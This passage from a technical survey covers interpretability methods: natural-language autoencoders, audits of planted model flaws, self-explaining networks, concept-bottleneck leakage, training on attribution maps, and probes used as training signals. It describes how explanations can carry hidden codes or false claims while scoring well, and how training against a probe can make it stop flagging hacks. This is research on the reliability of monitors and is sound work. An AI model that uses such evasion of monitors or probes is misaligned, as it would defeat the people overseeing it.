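These tests would miss a code made of false claims. If V wrote "mirror" whenever an activation had some unrelated property, R would learn what "mirror" stood for, and the French translation would still mention a mirror. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial stories whose true content was known. Replacing R with a separately trained rebuilder exposed them. Where V had used a code, the wording mattered to the original R in 53–89% of cases but to the new rebuilder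 in only 8–23%. True claims kept their influence on the new rebuilder, so it wasn't simply worse.

Dingeto tested a publicly released autoencoder for the model Qwen2.5-7B by changing specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. The change made a detectable difference to the reconstruction for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but the reconstruction score clearly depends mostly on the general topic.

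*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more drastic experiment on the same model. Researchers told Claude to write false guesses for the first stage of training. The resulting autoencoder scored 0.68 on reconstruction, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims about the text were true. For the normal one, 7.6% were true, down from 21% before joint training. The score probably stayed high because even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word is especially useful for rebuilding the activation. These autoencoders were much less accurate than Anthropic's, so the percentages don't apply to Anthropic's, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can score well on reconstruction even when its descriptions are almost entirely false.

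More training on the score doesn't reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that results on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions got worse at revealing when an old book was written and how a model had solved a maths problem, while the reconstruction kept improving. For a further 50 rounds, they then rewarded V for true claims about the text and penalised it for false ones, which made such claims substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge could check only claims about the text, so claims about the model's reasoning may not have become more accurate.

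### Flaws nobody planted

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a real one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines when a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of readings on average, but in only 10.8% when the habit came from examples mixed into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise.

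This greatly affects how much evidence a clean audit provides. Suppose an oracle never raises a false alarm. If it catches 41.1% of flaws, it is about 1.7 times as likely to find nothing in a clean model as in a flawed one. If it catches 10.8%, the ratio is only 1.1. For a flaw that nobody planted, we don't know which detection rate applies, if either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise calls it unclear whether a tool's benefits on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. In most of these tests, the oracles could also compare the model with a version from before it had the habit, but auditors of a real model often have no such version.

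A tool can also get no credit for a correct finding. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the flaws that Llama already had, so an agent that reported one of those flaws instead of the planted behaviour would fail.

Flaws that nobody planted can provide evidence when someone later finds their cause. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, and the researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The tool succeeded in this case, but such cases come to light because the tool helped, so we can't use them to estimate how many flaws it misses.

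The audit of the misaligned Haiku does give a success rate, but it relied on knowing which layer to read, which an auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned its separate habits but never the idea behind them.

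## Models built to explain themselves

An explanation computed after a network makes a prediction can describe something the network didn't do. Some designers try to rule this out by splitting the network in two. The first part produces the explanation, and the second makes the prediction from the explanation alone, so the prediction must have depended on the explanation. People often call such a network "faithful by construction".

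### A code in the choice of words

In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed a network of this kind for classifying text. It has two parts. A selector reads the whole document and chooses a few words, and a predictor receives only those words and outputs a label. The two parts train together, without anyone marking the right words in advance. The training loss rises when the label is wrong or when the selection is too long or too scattered.

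*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls the main advantage of this design "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that no unselected word contributed to the prediction. Attention maps don't guarantee this, because the hidden state at one word can contain information from another.

Suppose the selector learns to show the first word of every positive film review and the second word of every negative one. The predictor then receives "This film is a joy" as "This" followed by blanks, and "The plot is dull" as a blank, then "plot", then more blanks. It only has to check whether the first position is blank. If the selector sorts the reviews correctly, the predictor scores 100% with the shortest possible explanations, even though the word "This" is not evidence that a film is good.

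The guarantee also fails here for the network as a whole. The predictor never receives the word "dull", but changing "dull" to "superb" makes the selector show "The" instead of "plot", which changes the label. The unselected word therefore determines the prediction through the selector. Removing the blanks to hide the words' positions wouldn't solve the problem, since the selector could show "the" for one class and "a" for the other.

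### When joint training favours a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that joint training favours such codes under fairly ordinary conditions. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of features selected, then the best-scoring solution selects at most one feature, whatever the real reasons for the label are. With 784 pixels, the choice of a single pixel can encode any of 784 classes. Larger selections can also encode probabilities, since ten features allow 1,024 different selections and the predictor can attach a different set of probabilities to each.

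The theorem describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. Jethani and colleagues therefore trained L2X, an existing selector–predictor method, on handwritten digits and let the selector show the predictor only one pixel per image. The predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image.

To expose the code, they trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being hidden. Random hiding carries no information about the digit, so EVAL-X can't learn a code from it. They then gave EVAL-X the pixels each method had selected.

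| Method | Training of the two parts | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Joint | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | Joint | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | Joint | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Predictor learns from random selections | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. Its predictor learns from random selections, and its selector has to find a small set of pixels that works with that predictor. BASE-X uses the same optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly, so joint training probably explains most of the gap between the two methods. Dingeto similarly tested natural language autoencoders by replacing the rebuilder with one that had not trained alongside the describer.

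REAL-X's 86.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because its own predictor and EVAL-X learn the same way. If random hiding causes mistakes on very small selections, for example, both will probably make them. Jethani and colleagues also had two radiologists rank the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays. The radiologists ranked them by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, and L2X had 3.57. The radiologists could only judge plausibility, but their errors are unlikely to match EVAL-X's.

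### Features that only switch between cases

An explanation can also be correct but leave out something essential. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on different drinks in different weather. Below 20°C, profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate, and from 20°C upwards, on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. Temperature matters every day because it determines which drinks count, and Ellinson and colleagues call it a switch feature.

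A jointly trained selector can hide the temperature on every warm day by replacing it with zero, and the predictor can learn that zero means warm. The predictions stay as accurate and the selection gets shorter, but no explanation for a warm day mentions the temperature. Jethani and colleagues proved a version of this result for decisions that branch like a tree. In their medical example, the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death.

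Ellinson and colleagues prove that a jointly trained pair can omit the switch at least as often as the most common case occurs, with no loss of accuracy. Their artificial tests had two equally common cases, so the pair could omit it half the time. INVASE identified the switch in about 51% of examples and L2X in about 58%, while REAL-X typically identified it in all of them. INVASE found 83–90% of the relevant features overall in these tests, and that share rose above 99% when the researchers added the missing switch by hand.

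Their own method, Hide&Seek, keeps joint training but replaces hidden features with random values from the data. A hidden temperature then looks like any other temperature, so it can't serve as a code for warm weather. Strictly, this works only if each feature is either fully hidden or fully shown, and if the random values are consistent with the visible ones. For example, a random temperature of 35°C on a day with record hot chocolate sales could reveal that the temperature had been replaced. Hide&Seek doesn't strictly meet either condition, because it draws each random value separately and blends it with the real one. It still identified the switch more than 99% of the time when the features were strongly correlated.

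Preventing the leak doesn't make the selection accurate. In a test with real credit-card data and artificial labels, roughly a third of the features Hide&Seek selected in the tasks with a switch were irrelevant.

### Training the two parts separately

Joint training can produce a poor explanation even without a code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* gives the example of a text with two sentences, the first more informative than the second. If the selector starts by showing the second sentence, the predictor learns to use only that one, and the loss is 2. The loss would fall to 1 if both parts switched to the first sentence, but it would rise to 10 if only the selector switched, so training can get stuck. The predictor does use the second sentence, but only because training happened to start there.

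The four researchers from the two sides of the attention debate worked together on FRESH, a method that avoids joint training (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*). FRESH first trains a classifier on whole documents and scores each word using attention or gradients. It then keeps the top-scoring 10–30% of the words and trains a new classifier that receives only those words. The scores needn't be faithful to the first classifier, because the second one makes the prediction. On film reviews, FRESH achieved an F1 of 0.94 with 30% of the words, compared with 0.95 for the full text and at most 0.87 for the 2016 design.

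FRESH doesn't train the selector on the predictor's success, so training doesn't push the selector to develop a code. But the predictor still learns from the selections, so it can use any code they contain. Suppose the selector tends to pick the opening words of positive reviews and the closing words of negative ones. The predictor could then learn to distinguish openings from endings. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to ROAR, which also trains a new network on what an explanation has left visible. REAL-X avoids the problem by training its predictor on random selections. But that predictor must handle any subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with every feature added.

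Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only which text the predictor used, not why the selector chose that text or how the predictor used it. Their study of human readers adds another reason for caution, because a passage can be enough for the right answer without containing the words that mattered most. People who saw only FRESH's passage from a film review judged correctly whether the review was positive 92% of the time, compared with 84% for a random passage of the same length. On questions about a text, the figures were 69% and 65%.

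### Concept bottleneck models

When a model explains itself by selecting words or pixels, the reader has to work out what they mean. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts named concepts, such as "black wings", and then predicts the label, such as the species of bird, from those concepts. If a predicted concept is wrong, a person can correct it and the model will update the label.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe the usual joint training as minimising

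λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the label).

A small λ puts more emphasis on the label. The predicted concepts are usually numbers between 0 and 1, so they can carry information that the true concepts don't. When they do, this is called leakage.

Parisini and colleagues demonstrate leakage with two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is "yes" if either concept is present. When they set λ to 0.01, the values for concept 1 followed the label more closely than the concept. The invented values in this table show how that can happen:

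| True concept 1 | True concept 2 | Label | Predicted value of concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the prediction for concept 1 is right in every row. But any value above 0.25 for concept 1 means the label is "yes", so the second part of the model can ignore concept 2. Suppose a person sees that concept 1 is absent in the second row and changes 0.4 to 0. The correction is accurate, but it changes the model's label from right to wrong.

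### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure this with a score for each concept:

leakage = [I(predicted concept; label) − I(true concept; label)] / H(label).

H is the total uncertainty about the label, and I, the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty the concept removes. Negative results count as zero. If the four rows of the table are equally common, the true value of concept 1 removes 38% of the uncertainty and the predicted values remove all of it, so the score is 0.62. A second score measures extra information about the other concepts.

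Measuring accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. In one comparison on pictures of 3D shapes, two models had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the label. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. One model lost no accuracy, while the other's accuracy fell 67 percentage points below what true concepts should allow. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, the score for leakage about the label correlated with this loss of accuracy at 0.49 to 0.84.

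In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) instead compare two trained classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together. If the second is less uncertain about the label, the predicted concepts must contain information that the true ones don't. In the table above, this measure would be zero because the two true concepts already determine the label. The leak there puts information about concept 2 in the wrong place but adds none from outside the list of concepts.

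In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using a list of concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. Joint training can store signs of spread in the number for the grade, and a doctor who corrects the grade may then erase them. Makonnen and colleagues' measure is designed for leaks of information from outside the list, but they tested it mainly on artificial data. The estimates generally fell as they built in less leakage, though a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

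Rounding every concept to yes or no reduces leakage but may not eliminate it. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounded concepts still leaked, while Parisini and colleagues treat their "hard" models as free of leakage by definition. Differences in training may explain the disagreement. Systematic mistakes in the predicted concepts can encode extra information, for example if a model marks wings as black whenever the bird is a certain species. The second part of the model can learn this code if it trains on predicted concepts, but not if it trains only on true ones, as in Parisini and colleagues' hard models.

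### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that standard training doesn't require the bottleneck to let through only the named concepts, even though the word "bottleneck" implies this. The number for "black wings" must predict whether the wings are black, but training doesn't penalise it for containing other information.

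They left some facts about each picture off the concept list and tested whether the bottleneck still contained them. In one set of pictures, where the task was to name an object's shape, the bottleneck removed 28% of the uncertainty about a horizontal position that was off the list but useful for the task, compared with 35% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck also removed 7% of the uncertainty about a vertical position that was not useful for the task.

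Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty for any difference between a concept's number and the value predicted from the true concept alone. At the strongest setting, both leaks fell to zero, but the model's accuracy at naming the shape dropped from 99.9% to 24.9%, even though it still predicted every concept correctly. Most of the original model's accuracy had therefore come from information missing from its explanation. The penalty was much less effective on the varied photographs of CIFAR-10, where the leftover information fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

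### A defence of leakage

Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues for "benign" leakage, in which extra information makes up for the missing concepts while a person can still correct the information about each named concept.

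His main example is a model that identifies birds through a bottleneck of 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed activations. During training, an extra loss term sets the 22 concepts to their true values and penalises the model if it still predicts the wrong label. The resulting model was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a non-leaky model with the same 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting the concepts in his model also improved its accuracy.

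Espinosa Zarlenga compared which activations had the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the leaky model's top five were also in the non-leaky model's top five, compared with only 2.01 without the extra training term. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. With 500 unnamed activations available, training could easily have pushed the named concepts out of the top five, so the high overlap is evidence that the leaky model uses those concepts much as the non-leaky one does.

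But a top-five list can miss a large combined effect. If five concepts each have a weight of 1 and 500 unnamed activations each have a weight of 0.1, the activations have ten times the total weight. Something outside the 22 concepts must account for the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy. The improvement after corrections is also weaker evidence than the overlap, because the extra term trained the model to give the right label when its concepts are correct. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga used this term on an ordinary network without training it to predict concepts, and that network also responded well to corrections.

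He replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list can't fully explain the right answer either. This is persuasive when the extra information has its own unnamed activations, because a user can see that part of the model is unexplained. It is less persuasive when the information is hidden in the number for "black wings", because the explanation then looks complete, and a user who corrects that number may change the label for the wrong reason.

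### Maps that add up to the prediction

Image networks can also have an explanation built into the prediction. An ordinary image classifier ends with a grid of activations, averages them over all positions, and computes the class scores from the average. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) reverses the last two steps. The network computes a score for each class at each position, which gives one map per class, and then averages each map to get the score for that class. If a map has four positions with scores of 8, 0, 0 and 0, the class score is 2, and all of it comes from the first position.

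Djoumessi and Berens tested this on photographs of the retina, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The redesigned networks were about as accurate as the originals. For ResNet-50, accuracy stayed at 89.9% on the retinal photographs and fell from 95.3% to 94.2% on the X-rays.

For ResNet-50, the redesign changes less than it seems to. That network has a single layer after the averaging, which computes a weighted sum, and

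weights × (average of the activations) = average of (weights × activations).

The two orders give the same class score. The map is also the same as the one produced by class activation mapping, an older post hoc method, so anyone could have computed it from an ordinary ResNet-50. A map can therefore add up exactly to the prediction whether or not its designers call it built in. The order matters for VGG-16, the other network in the study, which has several layers after the grid.

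The map's arithmetic is exact, but its positions are easy to misread. Each position draws on a large area of the picture, so a high score at one point needn't come from the pixels directly beneath it. When Djoumessi and Berens removed the highest-scoring patches of the retinal photographs, guided backpropagation best predicted the effect on the network's confidence. It had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, yet it beat Soft-CAM, whose map the network uses to compute its answer. Soft-CAM did better on the other two datasets, and a version of it came first on the X-rays.

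That version is trained with an extra penalty that pushes most of the map towards zero. The resulting map looks more focused, and on some images it matched doctors' annotations better. But the network can keep the penalty low by gathering information from a wide area into a few positions, so a sparse map doesn't prove that the network relies on a small part of the image.

These designs are therefore "faithful by construction" only in their last step. The predictor uses the selected words, the label is computed from the concept values, and the class score is the average of the map. The part of the network that produces the explanation has no such guarantee and is as opaque as any other network. In the positive review, for example, the predictor received only the word "this", but the reason for the prediction was "joy".

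## Training on explanations, with irrelevant ones as a control

Developers can also train a network to produce better explanations without changing its design, by adding a loss term that grows when the network's attribution map highlights the wrong part of the input. Because the map is now trained directly, it may improve because the network has started to rely on the right things, or only the map may have changed. Developers often cite higher accuracy as evidence that the network's reasons improved. In one well-known case, however, researchers got the same rise in accuracy by training the map to highlight the wrong regions.

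### A penalty on marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed penalising a network for relying on pixels that an expert has marked as irrelevant. Each pixel d gets a value A_d, which is 1 if the expert marked it and 0 otherwise. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, the loss for one picture is

(error in the label) + λ Σ (A_d × g_d)²,

where g_d is the gradient, with respect to pixel d, of the network's log probabilities summed over all classes. Unmarked pixels add nothing to the penalty.

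Suppose someone has marked the grass in a photograph of a cow. For one update, the program runs the network, computes the gradient map, and adds up the squared values that fall on the grass. It then works out how each weight affects the ordinary error and this total, which for the total means taking the gradient of a gradient. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

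In the earlier cow-and-grass example, x1 stood for the cow, x2 for the grass, and every training picture contained both or neither. Suppose the network computes 0.2x1 + 0.8x2. For a picture with both, the result is 1, which is correct, so the ordinary error doesn't change the weights. The penalty, in simplified form, is proportional to 0.8², so the update lowers the weight on the grass, say to 0.76, and the result becomes 0.96, which is slightly too low. At the next update, the ordinary error pushes both weights up while the penalty keeps pulling the grass weight down. After many updates, the weights approach 1 for the cow and 0 for the grass.

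Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations will change the behaviour too. That holds for this weighted sum but not for every network. The earlier curve, 3x2² − 2x2³, also satisfies the penalty, even though it relies entirely on the grass.

Ross and colleagues' main test therefore didn't depend on the map. They put a small grey square in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 55% of the test pictures right, compared with 96% for the same design trained and tested on digits without squares. Penalising the gradient at the squares' pixels brought accuracy back to about the level without squares. They also mention that penalising the gradient at every pixel can itself improve a network's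 performance on new data. A gain in accuracy might therefore come from using any gradient penalty, rather than from applying it to the right pixels.

### Teaching a network to look where people look

In visual question answering, a network answers questions about pictures. Networks often learn to answer from the question alone, for example by outputting "yellow" for every question about the colour of bananas. Researchers built the dataset VQA-CP to detect this habit by making the common answers differ between the training and test sets. The usual answer to "What sport...?" might be tennis in training and volleyball in testing.

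Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to make such a network rely on the picture. For about 6% of the data, they had maps of where people looked. People had made these maps by sharpening parts of a blurred picture until they could answer the question. The network divides a picture into regions likely to contain objects, and their method, HINT, measures each region's importance by the gradient of the correct answer's score. Whenever the network and the people rank two regions in opposite orders, the loss grows by the difference between the network's two importance scores.

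Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.5% to 46.7%. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights instead, accuracy was 39.4%. They argue that later layers may not use the regions with high attention weights, whereas the gradient depends on the whole network. To check this, they hid regions one at a time and ranked them by the effect on the answer. This ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the gradient and 0.10 with attention.

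They concluded that HINT makes a network give the right answers for the right reasons. That conclusion also assumes that a network could do better on VQA-CP only by looking in the right places.

### The same gain from irrelevant regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this assumption in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They reran HINT and a related method, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), which penalises a network if the correct answer depends more on unimportant regions than on important ones. Then they repeated the training with the wrong regions. One version reversed the human scores, so the regions people had ignored became the most important. Another gave the regions fixed random scores, and a third drew new random scores on every pass through the data. The table gives average accuracy over five runs on VQA-CP, in percent.

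| Regions used in training | HINT, test set | SCR, test set | HINT, training set | SCR, training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Changing random | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

The choice of regions made almost no difference to test accuracy, even when the regions kept changing and the network had no consistent location to learn to rely on.

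Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, a general term for anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Every version did worse than the ordinary network on the training set. For yes-or-no questions, "no" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" in the test set, so a network that learns the training set's pattern of answers less thoroughly will do better on the test set. Accuracy on these questions rose from 41% to between 65% and 75% in all eight versions. Accuracy on questions about numbers, which depend heavily on finding objects in the picture, stayed between 11% and 14%.

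The regularisation account makes two predictions, and both held. First, making the network rely less on the training set's common answers should hurt when the test set has the same common answers. On such a dataset, all eight versions scored 3 to 5 points below the ordinary network. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain there, but they had also continued ordinary training on pictures without human maps. Second, another way of disturbing the training should work just as well. Shrestha and colleagues added a term that pushes the network to score every possible answer, right or wrong, as zero. They applied it to 1% of the training data, without any maps, and reached 48.9%.

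Regularisation is useful in itself, but higher accuracy is not evidence that a network has learned to rely on the right parts of its input. Tomani and Cremers (2022), in *CHALLENGER*, use attribution maps to choose which parts of the training inputs to alter, and they present the resulting gains as regularisation.

The control refutes that inference for HINT and SCR on this dataset, but it doesn't rule out that the training affected which regions the networks relied on. The correlation between HINT's importance scores and the human ones was 0.10 after training on relevant regions, about 0.05 after training on random regions, and about zero after training on irrelevant ones. With relevant regions, the network's most important region was among the three that people found most relevant in 30% of its correct answers, more than in any other version of HINT. So the human maps had some influence,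 though in the other 70% of correct answers the network's top region was not one of those three.

Equal overall accuracy can also hide differences between question types. On questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers, SCR scored 48.0% with relevant regions and 45.1% with random ones. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 70.3% with relevant regions and 74.7% with random ones. The relevant regions may have helped more with questions that required looking at the picture but done less to weaken the habit of answering "no". The significance tests covered only overall accuracy, so this is a guess.

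### Scoring a network on what it trained to do

A more direct way to judge this kind of training is to score the map itself. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used boxes that people had drawn around objects and measured

localisation = (positive attribution inside the box) / (all positive attribution).

They used this measure both as a score and, with a minus sign, as a training loss. Of the four losses they compared, this one gave the best trade-off between localisation and classification accuracy. Another loss, which pushes the map to fill the box evenly, did best on a score for overlap between the map and the box. Each of these two losses did best on the score it most resembled.

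Rao and colleagues scored the networks on new pictures, so the improvement isn't just memorisation. But training favours any change that raises the localisation score, and some such changes have no effect on what the network relies on. Suppose the last layer has one unit for the cow, inside the box, and one for the grass, outside it, and the network computes

6 × cow + 4 × grass.

One of the maps in the study multiplies each activation by its gradient. For a picture with both a cow and grass, it gives 6 to the cow and 4 to the grass, so localisation is 60%. Now replace the grass unit with one that is on when there is no grass:

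6 × cow − 4 × (no grass) + 4.

This formula gives the same result as the first for every possible picture, so the network relies on the grass exactly as much as before. But when grass is present, the new unit is zero and receives no attribution, so localisation is 100%.

Classification accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the map. On the ordinary datasets, accuracy usually fell somewhat when localisation improved, though one type of network gained 7.2 points in localisation and 1.4 in F1. But the test pictures in these datasets have the same typical backgrounds as the training pictures, so relying on the backgrounds does little harm to a network's accuracy.

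The most informative test used Waterbirds-100, a set of artificial pictures. In the training set, land birds always appear on land and waterbirds always on water, while the test set also includes the opposite pairings. Rao and colleagues trained some networks to focus on the bird, using the inside of the box, and others to focus on the background, using the outside. They used boxes for only 1% of the training pictures. Naming the type of bird and naming the background have identical training labels, so only the boxes indicate which task the network should learn.

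The useful test pictures show waterbirds on land, where the network has to classify by either the bird or the background. The table gives the percentage of these pictures that it classified by the bird. For networks trained to focus on the background, this is 100 minus their reported accuracy at naming the background.

| Network and layer where the loss acts | No guidance | Trained to focus on the bird | Trained to focus on the background |
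|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos (designed to produce its own map), input | 43.4 | 56.1 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, last layer | 53.7 | 60.7 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, input | 53.7 | 47.9 | 47.6 |

In the first two rows, the networks moved in opposite directions depending on which region the loss favoured. Regularisation alone can't easily explain that, which is good evidence that the training changed what the networks relied on. In the last row, the choice of region made no difference. Ordinary networks' input-level maps are noisy, which may make them hard to train on.

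### CAMAL and removal tests

In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) train on outlines of objects instead of boxes. They compute a GradCAM map, which they call the model's attention. They then add β − α to the loss, where α is the map's average value inside the outline and β is its average value outside. They test this with six networks on each of three datasets: breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers.

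The maps matched the outlines far better after training. For one transformer on the pet photographs, the overlap rose from 8% to 80%. This improvement is expected because the loss rewards the match.

Hundal and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, replacing removed pixels with black. The area under the deletion curve was 13.6% lower than for ordinary networks, and the area under the insertion curve was 6.4% higher, both improvements. Their headline improvement of over 35% comes from a different comparison, with networks trained on rough regions derived from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. Those networks often produced worse maps than networks with no such training. For ResNet on the pet photographs, their maps overlapped the outlines by 2.5%, compared with 10.8% for the ordinary network.

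Even the smaller improvement is hard to interpret, because both the network and the order of removal changed. When a map covers the whole animal, the animal's pixels are removed first, which would probably lower an ordinary network's confidence quickly too. Researchers could check this by removing pixels from the images in the order given by the CAMAL map and measuring the ordinary network's confidence. If it fell just as fast, the training would have produced a better map without necessarily changing what the network relies on.

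Networks trained with CAMAL also classified more accurately than ordinary networks in most of the 18 combinations. But training on the CLIP regions worked about equally well, and each method was ahead in roughly half of the combinations. This is a weaker control than the one for HINT because the CLIP regions weren't random, and Hundal and colleagues didn't train with random outlines. Still, training on much poorer regions gave similar accuracy, which suggests that regularisation could account for a good part of the gain.

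### Designing a better comparison

A study of explanation training should include a placebo group of networks trained in the same way, but on explanations that carry no useful information. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) includes such a group for pictures of digits with misleading grey squares and for similar pictures of clothing. The placebo explanation was a small rectangle that touched neither the square nor the object. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an ordinary network.

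| Method | Digits, placebo | Digits, correct region | Clothing, placebo | Clothing, correct region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | +3.3 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +31.1 |
| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +18.4 |

Nearly all of the gradient penalty's gain depended on marking the correct region, so it did not come merely from penalising gradients. On digits, CDEP, which penalises a different measure of a region's influence, worked almost as well with the placebo as with the correct region. HINT did much better with the correct region on digits but not in visual question answering, so a method can pass a placebo test on one task and fail it on another. The placebo should match the real explanation in size. The rectangle covered 15 pixels and the grey square 16, so the comparison is fair for the penalties. It is less even for HINT,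 whose correct region was the whole digit.

A network trained on an explanation map should be tested with an explanation method that the loss didn't use. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the grey square each method highlighted on the digits. After training with the gradient penalty, the gradient map highlighted 0.0% of it, but GradCAM still highlighted 13.3% and LIME 32.1%. For an ordinary network, GradCAM highlighted 38.7% and LIME 59.8%, so the training had an effect beyond the map it used. The remaining highlights may not mean that the network still used the square. The researchers also trained networks on extra copies of the pictures with the square randomised, without putting any map in the loss. These networks were just as accurate and had similar scores, 14.7% for GradCAM and 36.9% for LIME. But the gradient map still highlighted 7.3% of the square in them, so the 0.0%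 after the penalty probably reflects some fitting to the map.

Finally, the test data should include cases where the misleading cue is absent or, better, reversed. Friedrich and colleagues also studied photographs of skin lesions, some of which had a coloured patch beside the lesion. Training on GradCAM maps reduced the share of the patch that GradCAM highlighted from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy on photographs without patches stayed at 88.4%. The researchers see the better maps as proof that the method works. The accuracy figure can't confirm this, because a network that used both the patch and the lesion might do well on photographs without a patch. Adding patches to photographs of the other class would show whether the network's answers depend on the patch.

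Such test cases lose some of their value if developers also use them to choose settings, such as the strength λ of the penalty. But ordinary validation data contain the same misleading cue as the training data, so they may lead developers to choose too weak a penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend setting λ so that the two parts of the loss are about the same size, which requires no test data. In the Waterbirds experiment, Rao and colleagues removed the unusual pairings of bird and background from the validation set, so these pairings appeared only in the final test.

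## Probes as training signals, before and after

Researchers can test whether training on a probe makes it less reliable by measuring how well it detects something, using its score in training, and then measuring it again. Some researchers think developers should never train on a model's internals, but several groups ran such experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026. The probe worked almost as well after training in some experiments but stopped flagging anything in others.

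Most of these studies report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen bad response a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a response. Suppose a probe flags responses that score above 0.5. Before training, hacks score 0.9 and honest responses score 0.2. After training, hacks score 0.4 and honest responses score 0.1. The AUC is 1 both times, but the probe no longer flags the hacks after training.

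These experiments need comparison runs that don't train on the probe, because probes can lose accuracy even when they aren't used as a training signal. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied probes fitted on base language models after ordinary post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The probes worked nearly as well as before on the text the model was reading, but less well at the position where it forms its answer. In four of six model families, even newly fitted probes did worse there on at least one collection of texts.

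### Two ways to train against toxicity

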